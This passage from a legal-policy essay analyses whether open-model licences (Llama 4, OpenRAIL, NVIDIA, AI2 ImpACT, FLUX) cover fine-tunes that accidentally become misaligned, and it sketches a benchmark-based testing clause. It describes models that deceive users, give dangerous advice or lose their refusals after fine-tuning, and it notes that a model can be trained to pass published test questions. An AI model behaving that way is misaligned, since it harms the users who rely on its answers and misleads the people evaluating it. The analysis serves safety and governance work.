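Under that test, "allow others" could cover carelessness, and the firm's failure to look at its data would count against it. Even the Iowa court's "implied" knowledge might be enough if the warning signs were obvious. But California law governs the Llama 4 licence, so an English lease case would be persuasive at most. A more basic problem is that a person can allow a forbidden use only if somebody else makes one, and neither the hobbyist nor the company had a forbidden purpose. For items that require intention, "allow others" therefore only shifts the requirement to downstream users who had no such intention. For the other items, the outcome again depends on whether a harmful answer counts as a use.

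### The firm before and after it finds out

If the firm does not know that its model is misaligned, the better view is that sharing it breaks neither list. The firm had no forbidden purpose and did not intentionally remove a safety measure. The restrictions that do not mention intent either concern something other than misalignment or cover it only on a strained reading. The only real risk comes from BigCode's (a) and Meta's 1(a), which refer to unlawful activity. If a law forbids what the firm did, the firm may also have broken the licence, but the licence sets no standard beyond that law.

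Suppose the hospital's report reaches the firm. The firm tests its model on a few dozen everyday questions, sees advice about poisons and crime in the answers, and realises that it has published a misaligned model. It leaves the model online because customers like it.

The firm still doesn't want anyone to get hurt, but American law often treats people as intending a result when they are practically certain that it will follow, and the *Voisine* majority mentions practical certainty alongside purpose. At the 26.8% rate that researchers measured in one medical fine-tune, ten unrelated questions would produce at least one misaligned answer about 96% of the time, if the answers were independent. Everyday questions would probably cause less trouble than test questions, but a popular model answers thousands of them. A firm that has seen its model lie to customers and keeps selling it can hardly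 claim to be surprised when it lies again. The firm could then plausibly be accused of breaking Meta's ban on intentional deception, especially if it profits from the lies.

BigCode's wording is less strict. Four of its restrictions, (b), (d), (e) and (h), refer to purpose, which is narrower than intention. A firm can be sure that its model will spread false information and still not publish it "with the purpose of" harming others. If the firm had built on StarCoder and left the misaligned version online out of laziness, it might well have complied with Attachment A, unless a law required it to act.

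The firm's discovery more clearly changes how "allow others" applies. The Iowa court's requirement of knowledge is now met, and the firm can delete its page in a minute, so leaving the model up looks very much like tolerating whatever people do with it. Meta's item 4, on failing to disclose known dangers, also starts to apply. But a trait of the model is still not a use of it, so if the company's innocent chatbot was not a forbidden use before the firm found out, the discovery doesn't make it one.

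A licensor can bring about this change with a letter. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* advises licensors who find a derivative released without the required restrictions to contact its maker first, since the omission may be a mistake. If the maker is determined to release the model for restricted uses, the *FAQ* advises approaching the hosting site. The same steps would work for a misaligned model. After receiving a letter with examples of the model's answers, the firm could no longer claim not to know the model was misaligned.

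Deleting the page would stop new downloads but would not remove the hobbyist's merged model. The firm has no power over that copy, though it may have some influence. According to the lawyer Allyson Colby, the court in *Courtney Lodge v Blake* (2004), another English lease case, accepted that someone with no legal power to stop a nuisance might still have "suffered" it by failing to use influence that would have ended it. Meta's policy does not use the word "suffer", and the case does not bind a Californian court. But posting a warning on the old page and messaging the hobbyist would take the firm little effort, and without these steps it would be hard to argue that the firm had stopped allowing prohibited uses.

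## Which licence terms apply whatever the fine-tuner intended?

The pharmacy firm probably broke no use restriction before it learned that its model was misaligned, because those restrictions concern forbidden uses and most require a bad purpose. A few other terms might still apply. Effect-based clauses depend on what happened, whatever anyone intended. BigScience wrote two about discrimination in 2022, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, wrote one about safety guardrails in 2025. Neither kind of clause lasted long in newer licences. Terms that make a fine-tuner pay for claims against the original developer also apply regardless of fault, and these have lasted much better.

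### Discrimination that nobody intended

The RAIL Initiative announced a general OpenRAIL-M licence in August 2022. Item (k) forbids any use "intended to or which has the effect of" discriminating against people because of a legally protected characteristic. Item (i) applies the same phrase to discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality. BigCode kept both items in its later version of the licence, but narrowed them to uses "intended to" discriminate or harm.

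Suppose a company uses a misaligned derivative to sort job applications, and the model marks women down. Under BigScience's wording, the company has broken the licence even if it doesn't know this is happening. Under BigCode's wording, it hasn't unless the result is also illegal, because the licence bans unlawful use. Employment law in many countries forbids some unintentional discrimination, so the change in wording probably matters less for protected characteristics than for item (i), since few laws stop an employer from rejecting people for their personality.

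The fine-tuner is less directly connected to the harm than the company that used the model for hiring. The BigScience licence counts fine-tuning as a use, so a licensor could argue that the training itself had a discriminatory effect, but the company's decision contributed at least as much to that effect.

Neither version covers the advice about the bath, because the harm has to be "based on" something about the victim, and the gas would have injured anyone who followed the advice.

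These two items were part of BigCode's larger rewrite of BigScience's 13 restrictions. BigCode cut the reference to effects from these two and added words about purpose or intention to five others.

| Subject | BigScience, August 2022 | BigCode, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour or personality | (i) use "intended to or which has the effect of" discriminating or harming | (j) use "intended to" discriminate or harm |
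| Legally protected characteristics | (k) use "intended to or which has the effect of" discriminating | (l) use "intended to" discriminate |
| Personal data | (d) data that "can be used to harm" someone | (e) data spread "with the purpose of" harming others |
| Defamation and harassment | (f) no state of mind | (g) "intentionally" |
| Impersonation | (g) "without their consent" | (h) "for purposes of deception" |
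| Vulnerable groups | (j) exploiting them "in order to" distort their behaviour | (k) the same, with "intentionally" added |
| Medical advice | (l) all of it | (m) only advice "intended to be a substitute" for a professional's |

The old medical item shows how badly a rule that applies regardless of intent can fit the problem. The pharmacy firm would have broken it by building a product for patients on a BigScience-licensed model, even if the model had given perfect medical advice.

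BigCode made all seven changes in a little over four months. Its interim *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022), dated 22 December, still has the older wording in every case, and the OECD's catalogue entry, *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, describes the final licence as current on 4 May 2023.

The drafters do not seem to have explained the changes. BigCode published a list of its main departures from the BigScience licence, but the only change to the use restrictions it mentions is the new ban on malware. The same page still attributes the harms that the restrictions address to "technical limitations" as well as to users' intentions, although the rewrite removed much of the wording that could cover harms from such limitations.

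The most likely explanation is pressure from companies. According to OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), the redesign was meant to ease the concerns of commercial users, whose lawyers had trouble interpreting the restrictions and matching them to the wording of existing contracts. A BigCode taskforce tested some of the clauses against real commercial contracts. A company that can't honestly promise that a language model will never have a discriminatory effect can still promise not to intend one. This explanation is an inference, because the changes the OECD entry describes give companies more freedom in how they phrase the restrictions when they pass them on, which is different from making the restrictions narrower.

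BigCode openly dropped one other term unrelated to intent, BigScience's requirement that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. If the original developer found a fault and published a fix, that requirement would have given the developer some basis for asking people to switch, although it would not have fixed anyone's derivative.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

In June 2024, NVIDIA's Open Model License contained no clause about guardrails. It acknowledged accidents by encouraging licensees to take reasonable measures against "unintended bias" and harm to others, but it did not require these measures.

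The guardrail clause was in place by 6 January 2025, in the version of the licence that accompanies NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, a set of safety filters for the company's Cosmos video models. Under this clause, a licensee's rights "automatically terminate" if the licensee bypasses, disables, circumvents or reduces the efficacy of any safety guardrail in the model. The clause also protects technical limitations, encryption and authentication. NVIDIA (2025) kept it unchanged in the 28 April revision. A separate community licence that NVIDIA issued the same month has a similar ban that also covers guardrails in derivatives.

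By September 2025 the company had added an exemption for licensees who have a "substantially similar Guardrail". The version that NVIDIA published on 24 October 2025 requires the substitute guardrail to be appropriate for the licensee's use case. The guardrail clause is absent from the new licence that NVIDIA wrote for its Nemotron language models in December 2025 and from the Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released on 2 April. By their terms, both newer licences are irrevocable and end only if the licensee sues over patents or copyright in the model or its outputs.

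Some older models still carry the clause. In November 2026, NVIDIA's page for *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, a Cosmos video model, still had a warning of automatic termination and no mention of the exemption.

#### Would accidental damage have counted?

Suppose the pharmacy firm had started from an NVIDIA language model in April 2025, and its medical training had weakened the model's refusals without anyone noticing. Read literally, NVIDIA's clause doesn't require intent, unlike Meta's ban on removing safety measures. "Bypass" and "circumvent" suggest a deliberate act, but a firm can "reduce the efficacy of" a safeguard by accident.

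The context supports the opposite reading. The clause's other examples are encryption, digital rights management and authentication, all of which people tamper with, so a court might read the whole list as a ban on tampering. The licence also expressly permits fine-tuning. Since even harmless training data can weaken refusals, the literal reading would end the rights of many people who had done only what the licence permits.

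It is also unclear whether a learned habit of refusing is a guardrail "contained in the Model". The best argument that it is one is that NVIDIA's definition of the model includes "learnt weights" and "parameters", and training stores the habit entirely in those numbers.

But the guardrail NVIDIA shipped with Cosmos is a set of filters that run before and after the video model. The first checks the user's request against a list of forbidden words, and a separate classifier then checks it for subjects such as violence and weapons. After the model has made a video, another classifier looks for unsafe images, and a face filter blurs any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. A user can switch these filters off or change their settings, which would explain why the clause mentions a guardrail's "hyperparameter" (a setting that a person chooses). Fine-tuning the video model doesn't change the filters,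 and NVIDIA tells developers that it expects them to fine-tune the model.

NVIDIA later applied the licence to a small model that interprets video for robots and answers in text. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails" before they deploy the model. Here too, "guardrails" seems to mean something that people add to a model. The narrower reading of the clause, under which the firm keeps its licence, is therefore more convincing, especially if a court resolves doubts against the company that wrote it.

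The clause fits emergent misalignment even less well than it fits weakened refusals. A guardrail stops a model from producing something it should not, usually something a user has asked for. But the question about the bath was innocent, and no model should refuse it. The clause would cover the answer only if "guardrail" meant the model's good behaviour in general.

The September 2025 exemption gives little help to someone who causes the damage by accident. A developer who removes a filter on purpose knows to replace it, but the firm has no reason to replace refusals it believes still work. The exemption would protect the firm only if it had added its own filter as a precaution and that filter was similar enough to what the training had damaged.

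A fine-tuner who weakened Cosmos-Reason2's refusals by accident could also argue that they never agreed to the most relevant term, which covers reducing a guardrail's efficacy. The model's page asks people to accept a shortened form of the licence before they download the model, and that form mentions bypassing or disabling a guardrail but not reducing its efficacy. The fuller notice further down the page includes all three.

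#### Why did NVIDIA drop it?

NVIDIA does not appear to have given a reason. It came closest in May 2026, when it adopted OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models, for future releases in four of its model families. In the announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), which publishes OpenMDW, NVIDIA's Kari Briski said the move would help establish a "simpler, more consistent standard". A few months earlier Bryan Catanzaro, another NVIDIA vice president, had said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that any friction means fewer people try a model. Catanzaro was talking about installation and speed, but a licence that can end without warning also adds friction.

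The licence texts suggest that NVIDIA dropped the guardrail clause as part of a wider removal of terms. It also removed its ethics terms, its special category for narrow-purpose models and its right to change the agreement later. The new text closely follows Apache 2.0. Nothing indicates that NVIDIA considered accidental misalignment when it wrote the clause or when it dropped it.

Some users had noticed the clause. In the Reddit post *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, __JockY__ called it "great news" that one large Nemotron model had moved to terms without restrictions on changing guardrails. One post is weak evidence of how many people the old clause deterred.

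### Who pays if someone sues the original developer?

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. In the Llama 4 licence, the licensee promises to "indemnify and hold harmless" Meta against any third party's claim that arises out of, or relates to, the licensee's use or distribution of the Llama materials. The clause does not require the licensee to have done anything wrong.

Suppose the pharmacy firm had built on Llama 4, and the person injured by the gas sued Meta, arguing that Llama was too easy to corrupt. Meta couldn't rely on its disclaimers against this person, who never accepted the licence. But the licence's indemnity clause would let Meta ask the firm to pay Meta's legal fees and any damages. The firm couldn't avoid this by proving that it checked its data carefully or that the claim against Meta is groundless, because the clause covers claims whether or not they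 have merit. The clause also makes no exception for Meta's own mistakes, though a court might want clearer wording before making a small firm pay for those.

The firm's one textual argument is that Meta's indemnity doesn't mention derivative works. Meta defines the Llama materials as its own model and documentation, and elsewhere in the licence it adds "or any derivative works thereof" when it wants to include fine-tunes. The argument will probably fail, because the firm used Llama to make its derivative and "related to" is a broad phrase. NVIDIA's indemnity leaves less room for this argument because it has covered the model, derivatives and outputs since June 2024. NVIDIA kept the indemnity when it dropped the guardrail clause. A fine-tuner under the April 2026 agreement may therefore weaken a model's safeguards without losing the licence, but must still indemnify NVIDIA if someone sues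 over the result.

Termination affects the two indemnities differently. Meta lists the sections of its licence that survive termination, and the indemnity isn't among them. Ending the firm's licence could therefore weaken Meta's claim to be paid, at least for harm that happens afterwards. NVIDIA's guardrail clause ended only the licensee's "rights", which suggests the duty to indemnify continued.

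The OpenRAIL licences from BigScience and BigCode have a narrower indemnity. A licensee must indemnify the other contributors only if it offers its customers a warranty, support or something similar, and only for claims that result from that offer. A hobbyist who uploads a merged model without offering any of these owes them no indemnity.

An indemnity protects the developer and gives the injured user nothing directly. It doesn't require the fine-tuner to test or repair a model, and it has no effect until someone makes a claim against the developer. It may still encourage care among firms with money to lose, but it is close to worthless against a hobbyist with no money.

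The Llama 4, BigScience, BigCode and NVIDIA licences also make the licensee "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model. NVIDIA's October 2025 version adds responsibility for reading the documentation. In all four licences, the phrase appears in the developer's warranty disclaimer. Its main purpose is to stop a disappointed licensee from blaming the developer, although it can look like a duty to check a derivative before sharing it.

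OpenMDW has a comparable paragraph making the licensee solely responsible for "performing any due diligence". In *For Approval*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review list in August 2026, the licence's steward explained that the paragraph divides risk between the parties, imposes no duties on the licensee and cannot justify termination. The steward was discussing only OpenMDW, but the same reading fits the other four. A firm that never checks its model therefore accepts the risk of something going wrong, but does not break its licence by failing to check.

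### Are effect-based terms worth having?

Effect-based terms can cover accidents, and they spare the developer from having to prove what the fine-tuner intended. They also remove a reason to avoid testing. If a firm that fine-tunes a model is legally safe until it knows the model is misaligned, a test can only make its legal position worse. Effect-based terms also place the burden on the person who chose the training data, who can usually check it more easily than anyone else.

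However, under such a term, one of two equally careful firms could lose its licence through bad luck even if both did the same thing, because some models became misaligned in one training run but not in another on the same data. Neither BigScience nor NVIDIA set a threshold. NVIDIA's clause does not specify how much less effective a guardrail must become or which test applies, and measured rates of misalignment can change severalfold with the scoring method.

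The two approaches would affect safety research differently. BigScience's items require actual discrimination or harm, so a researcher who makes a bigoted model and keeps it private probably doesn't breach them. NVIDIA's clause depended on a change to the model, with no exception for research. On its broad reading, a researcher who fine-tuned an NVIDIA model to study how refusals break down would have lost the licence as soon as they did. The later exemption might not have helped, since putting an equivalent guardrail back could defeat the experiment's purpose.

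Automatic termination makes these problems worse. In *NVIDIA Prismer License* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell criticises an earlier NVIDIA licence for having no "cure provision", which would let someone fix a violation and keep the licence. The guardrail clause had none either. If that clause covered accidents, the firm's rights could have ended months before anyone knew, and every download it offered after that would have been unlicensed. The firm also could not have warned its users without publishing evidence against itself.

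The firm would also have lost the right to repair the model. A small amount of further training can undo emergent misalignment, but it creates another derivative, which a firm without a licence has no permission to make. Meta's terms are less harsh because Meta *may* end the licence after a breach but can choose to wait. A better effect-based term would give the fine-tuner notice and a fixed time to repair or withdraw the model, and would end the licence only if it did neither. No version of the OpenRAIL, Llama or NVIDIA licences described here includes such a process.

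## Must anyone test a fine-tune before sharing it?

The Llama, OpenRAIL and Gemma terms do not require anyone to test a derivative before sharing it. This leaves room for accidental misalignment to go unnoticed, because nobody can reliably predict how a training run will turn out, and the surest way to find out is to question the finished model. Some licences come close to requiring a test by asking for documentation, an impact report, output filters or a warning about known dangers. The pharmacy firm could comply with all of these and still publish its model without noticing anything wrong. A short test would probably have caught the problem, but a testing clause that also catches subtler cases without failing harmless models is much harder to write.

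### What the licences require instead

Meta's licence requires anyone who shares a fine-tune of Llama 4 to include a copy of the licence and a short notice, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". Google's terms, which still cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, require a copy of the terms, a notice, a statement that the fine-tuner modified the files, and an enforceable clause that passes on the use restrictions. A fine-tuner can meet all these requirements without running the model.

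BigCode's OpenRAIL licence goes a little further by requiring anyone who shares a modified model to keep the existing "Explanatory Documentation" and add documentation "of the same or better quality" about the changes. Explanatory Documentation covers model cards (pages that describe a model to the public), data cards and anything else meant to inform people about the model's characteristics.

A licensor could argue that this amounts to a duty to test. If the original model's card reports safety tests, a derivative's card that reports none is arguably of lower quality, and a tendency to recommend poisonous mixtures is a characteristic of a model. But the new documentation only has to cover "the changes made to create" the derivative, which most naturally means what the fine-tuner did to the model, not how it behaves afterwards. A firm that accurately describes its dataset and training settings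 has documented its changes.

The standard also depends on how well the original developer documented the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and found uneven coverage of subjects such as bias, fairness and privacy. If the original model is poorly documented, a fine-tuner can match the quality of its documentation in one paragraph.

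Even so, a plain description of the training data is useful. If the firm had said on its page that it bought several thousand medical answers in bulk and checked none of them, a careful hobbyist might have asked to see a sample.

### AI2's impact reports

In August 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, introduced its ImpACT licences, which came in three versions for models and datasets of low, medium and high risk (AI2, 2023). People could share derivatives of low-risk and medium-risk releases but not of high-risk ones.

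Under AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), a fine-tuner must tell AI2 the intended uses of a derivative before releasing it, normally by completing a Derivative Impact Report. According to AI2's overview of the licences, the form took a few minutes and asked for details such as a name, an email address, the intended use and how the fine-tuner had developed the derivative. AI2 relied on people to answer honestly.

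The pharmacy firm would have answered honestly that its model was for questions about medicines. The report would not have mentioned the misalignment, because the firm neither intended it nor knew about it. At most, the account of how the firm developed the model might have led a reader to ask about the data.

Other parts of the licence are better suited to accidents. Anyone who sues another person over the contents of that person's impact report loses their own licence, which makes candid reporting safer. AI2 must also give written notice of a material breach and allow 30 days to fix it before ending the licence, a repair period that the other licences lack.

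One of AI2's use restrictions contains a duty of care. It forbids fully automated decision-making unless the user has carried out "the requisite diligence" and put safeguards in place, following industry best practice, to prevent or mitigate harmful outputs. That could well require testing, whatever anyone's intentions. However, the restriction covers only automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that explains how to clean a bath.

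AI2 does not appear to have published the number of reports it received. In its overview, it mentioned only a plan to show the reports on its website. The licence also quickly lost its most prominent uses. AI2 had designed it for its OLMo language model, according to GeekWire, but VentureBeat reported that OLMo 1.7 came out under Apache 2.0. In its May 2024 newsletter, Ai2 (2024) announced that Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, was moving to a licence that requires little more than attribution, and said the change would make Dolma "significantly easier" to work with. AI2 extended the new terms to people who had already downloaded the data.

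AI2 kept the ImpACT licence for at least one dataset after that. In November 2024, people still had to accept the licence to get the dataset on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether AI2 has used the licence for anything new in 2026.

### Filters, reviews and regulators

A licence can also require checks on what a model produces. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers several of the company's image generators and any derivatives. People may use or distribute these models only if they maintain filters against unlawful or infringing content, or ensure that images are reviewed for such content before sharing them. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give paying customers the same choice. The company may also contact known users at random to check compliance, according to the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*.

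This kind of duty suits accidents well, because a filter checks the output and can stop a harmful answer even when nobody suspects the model. But these terms cover only unlawful or infringing material. Writing the dangerous advice about the bath was probably not unlawful in itself, so a language-model licence would have to extend the duty to such advice. It would also have to rely mostly on filters, since a person can review an image before publishing it but can't read every chatbot reply before the user does.

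The FLUX licence has a second relevant term, in the section that limits the company's liability. Anyone who uses a model where a fault could reasonably be expected to cause serious injury agrees to set up procedures that keep people reasonably safe if the model fails. A similar term in a language-model licence would fit the firm's product for pharmacies, but it would fit the company's general chatbot less well, because few people would class a question about stains as a high-risk use.

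The developer's own tests do not replace these duties. Before releasing the FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm to try nearly 4,000 prompts that sought sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports far fewer failures than in rival open models, but acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards would survive deliberate modification, such as fine-tuning. The company released the smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, which does not require people who modify them to filter anything.

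Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover a set of medical models, come closest to requiring an outside examination. Anyone who distributes a derivative must, "when applicable", seek authorisation from the relevant health regulator. This requirement adds little where the law already requires authorisation, and the fine-tuner only has to seek authorisation, not obtain it. A regulator assessing the firm's model as a medical product would presumably concentrate on its medical answers and might never ask it about cleaning.

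### The duty to disclose known dangers

Item 4 of Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 forbids licensees to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. Meta used the same words in its Llama 2 and Llama 3 policies. Item 4 is the only item in the policy that could require a fine-tuner to warn people about misalignment, whatever the model is used for.

Because the clause requires disclosure only of "known" dangers, it gives an advantage to firms that take less care. If two firms publish equally misaligned models but only one tests its model and finds the problem, only that firm must warn its users.

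The advantage is smaller than it seems, because a little further training can undo the misalignment, and a firm that repairs its model before release has much less to disclose. The clause therefore discourages testing mainly among firms that would neither repair a bad model nor disclose the problem, and their models are the ones that most need testing.

A licensor could also accuse the second firm of wilful blindness. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. An example would be a firm whose pharmacist found several wrong answers in the data and whose manager then cancelled the safety test to avoid a bad result. Wilful blindness requires actual suspicion, so the accusation would fail against a firm that had never thought about misalignment.

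Published warnings give the licensor a better argument. The policy doesn't specify who must know about a danger or require the danger to be certain. Professional fine-tuners can no longer call the risk from bad medical data obscure, so a firm that trains on unchecked medical answers arguably has a known danger to disclose even if it has never tested the model. Some dangers are also present before any fine-tuning. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B gave deceptive answers 46% of the time on Domingues and colleagues' questions, which pressure a model to contradict facts it has been given.

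Even if this argument succeeds, it may achieve little, because a fine-tuner could comply with one sentence, such as "This model may be misaligned and has not been tested." If every model page carried that sentence, it would not help readers tell a bad model from a good one, and they would soon ignore it.

The clause also protects only "end users". The pharmacists who use the firm's software are clearly end users, but the hobbyist and the company, who download the model to build on it, may not be. The person who asked about the bath is an end user of the company's chatbot, but the company knew of no danger. A firm that knew about the problem could therefore claim it complied by warning only its own customers.

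### What would a testing clause have to specify?

A clause that required only "reasonable testing" would leave fine-tuners unsure what to do and give the original developer little to enforce. A usable clause would have to specify which questions to ask, which model to compare the results with, who or what judges the answers, and how bad a result has to be to count as a failure.

Domingues and colleagues used the EMERGE benchmark to compare eight models on thirteen datasets. The benchmark contains 3,202 questions, about 400 for each of eight kinds of bad behaviour: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery of the user's opinions. Each model answers every question ten times.

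#### Which questions?

Most earlier studies used much shorter tests, often a set of eight questions that produces a single misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues also ran the eight-question test on all 104 of their fine-tuned models. The misalignment rate was a good guide to the overall amount of damage, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two measures (1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order).

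The score on the eight-question test was a poor guide to the kind of damage. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the test, yet EMERGE found a clear rise in discrimination. Models trained on wrong mathematics also averaged zero but had become considerably more deceptive. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. The largest difference was usually in deception, which is also one of the hardest faults for a customer to notice. Under a clause that limited only the test score, a deceptive model could be certified as safe.

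EMERGE would need changes before it could serve as a licence test. Many of its questions invite bad behaviour, for example by asking for instructions for a crime, whereas the person with the stained bath asked an innocent question. A licence test should include plenty of ordinary requests. EMERGE also leaves out questions about the subject of the training data, because it is meant to measure emergent misalignment. A licence test has no reason to leave them out, since a wrong dose can do a patient as much harm as a poisonous gas. These questions would also help to catch models that misbehave only when that subject comes up.

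The drafters would also have to decide whether to publish the questions. A fine-tuner can train a model to do well on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but then someone other than the fine-tuner has to run the test.

#### Compared with which model?

A fixed limit on bad answers would not work for some behaviours. Before any fine-tuning, the eight models in EMERGE gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the deception questions, but almost never expressed hostility to humans. Every original model would fail a 5% limit for deception, though all would pass the same limit for hostility. The test therefore has to measure how much the rate of bad answers has changed from the starting model.

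Domingues and colleagues express the change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If *r* is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, the shift is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). On average, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of deceptive answers by 23.7 percentage points from a base of 46.0%, a shift of about 0.45. Gemma-4-31B's rate rose by only 12.3 points, but from a base of 70.3%, so its shift was almost as large at about 0.43. A clause that counted percentage points would therefore rate the damage to the Llama models as about twice that to the Gemma models, even though the formula gives nearly equal shifts.

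When a derivative is built on another derivative, the test has to compare it with the original developer's release. If the hobbyist compared the merged model with the firm's model instead, the test might find no change, because the firm's model was already misaligned. A merge of two unrelated models has two original releases, so the clause would have to specify which one counts.

#### Who judges the answers?

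Nobody is likely to read thousands of answers for every fine-tune, so another AI model will usually judge them. Domingues and colleagues used two models as judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, and compared their judgements with a person's. Each model's agreement with the person was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception. These figures are rough because they come from one person's judgements of about 22 answers for each behaviour.

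The two judges agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.80, but they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A fine-tuner who fails the test should be able to ask for a person to read the disputed answers.

The clause must also name a judge that will still be available years later. Domingues and colleagues couldn't use several recent OpenAI models as judges, including GPT-6 Astra, because they don't provide the probabilities that EMERGE's scoring method needs. An open-weight judge is safer in this respect because a copy will work for as long as somebody keeps it.

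#### How bad is too bad?

EMERGE gives some guidance on where to set the limit. Domingues and colleagues also trained 104 control models on good answers, in most cases to the same questions. Only one, a Ministral model trained on secure code, had an average shift above 0.09, and it reached 0.275. A limit of 0.1 on the average would therefore have passed all but one of the harmless fine-tunes.

But it would also pass some harmful ones. Gemma-4-31B's average shift across all behaviours and datasets was just 0.079, despite the large rise in deception. A separate limit for each behaviour would detect that rise, but would also fail more harmless models. If each of eight independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, the model has about a 34% chance of failing at least one.

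The clause also has to specify how to treat incoherent answers. EMERGE leaves them out, and one of the Qwen models gave far fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning. If the clause doesn't cover this, a badly damaged model could pass on the few coherent answers it still gives.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a fine-tuner collects 300 independent answers and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate of bad answers were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049. The fine-tuner can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But at a 1% rate, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would still give about 100 bad answers a day.

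| Independent answers, all good | Rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of exposing a model that is bad 5% of the time | Chance of exposing a model that is bad 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | above 5% | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | above 1% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Severe misalignment is easy to find. One medical fine-tune gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, and at that rate, 20 independent answers would include at least one misaligned answer 99.8% of the time. If the pharmacy firm's model was anything like that one, an employee could have found the problem within minutes.

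Small changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the original model gives bad answers 0.5% of the time and the derivative 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the fine-tuner needs about 860 answers from each model. On average, about 4 of the original's answers and 17 of the derivative's would be bad.

These calculations assume a perfect judge. If 0.5% of answers are bad, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will flag about 10 good answers per 1,000 along with the 5 bad ones, so two thirds of the flagged answers will be harmless. A rule that allowed no flagged answers in 300 would fail a flawless model 95% of the time. In the comparison above, the same error rate would raise the number of answers needed from 860 to about 1,550 per model, even if the judge caught every bad answer. Having a person reread the few dozen flagged answers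 solves most of this problem, but it doesn't catch bad answers that the judge missed.

The answers also have to be independent. Thirty questions asked ten times each produce 300 answers, but a model that handles a question well once will often handle it well again. If it always responds to a given question in the same way, the 300 answers contain no more information than 30, and a clean result rules out only rates above about 10%, not 1%. Domingues and colleagues allow for this by treating each question, not each answer, as the unit when they calculate margins of error. A licence should require the same method, or simply set a minimum number of different questions.

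Variation between training runs matters less for a licence test than for research, because the test concerns only the model that the fine-tuner is about to share. But the fine-tuner has to repeat the test for each new version, however small the change.

### Who would pay?

The judge is the cheapest part. In September 2026, GPT-4.1-mini cost $0.20 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) to read text in large batches. EMERGE has the judge score each answer twice, once for behaviour and once for coherence. If each scoring takes about 1,000 tokens, judging 860 answers costs about 34 cents, and all 32,020 answers in a full EMERGE run cost about $13.

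Generating the answers takes longer. EMERGE limits each answer to 600 tokens, which would take up to 12 seconds on a home computer that produces 50 tokens a second. If every answer reached that limit, 60 answers would take 12 minutes, 860 would take nearly three hours and a full EMERGE run would take more than four days. Rented hardware that handles many questions at once would be much faster.

For the pharmacy firm, all of this is a minor expense next to buying the data and training the model. The largest expense would be a pharmacist's time to read the flagged medical answers, and the firm ought to have a pharmacist involved anyway. A hobbyist has no budget or staff and may post several merges a week, most of which few people will ever download. Four days of computing for each merge would make the hobbyist quit or switch to models under Apache 2.0, whose makers require no tests.

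The original developer is the obvious party to run the baseline test, because everyone who fine-tunes the same model needs the same baseline figures. The developer could run the test once and publish the results, which would halve the work for everyone else and stop fine-tuners from choosing a convenient baseline.

The rest of the burden could depend on how many people a model is likely to reach. Anyone who uploads a derivative would have to ask it 60 varied questions and read the answers, which would take an hour or two. Only those who sell a model or host it for the public would have to do the full comparison. The short test would miss many mildly misaligned models, but it would stop most severe cases before anyone merged them into other models.

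A clause could also leave out the pass mark and require fine-tuners only to publish their test results alongside the model. The company that hosted the chatbot could then have seen the results and decided whether the risk was acceptable. Fine-tuners would need protection like AI2's, or an honest bad result would become evidence against them. Unlike under Meta's clause on known dangers, a firm would gain nothing by avoiding finding out whether its model was dangerous, because skipping the test would itself be a breach.

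## Do the terms reach people who build on a fine-tune?

If the pharmacy firm publishes a test result, it can help the company with the chatbot only if the hobbyist passes it on. Licences already use pass-through clauses to require people to pass things on. But the clauses in the Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL terms mostly cover legal text, such as use restrictions and copyright notices, and in practice even that is often left out. Apart from BigCode's rule about keeping a model's documentation, they don't require anyone to tell the next recipient how the model behaves.

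### How the pass-through clauses work

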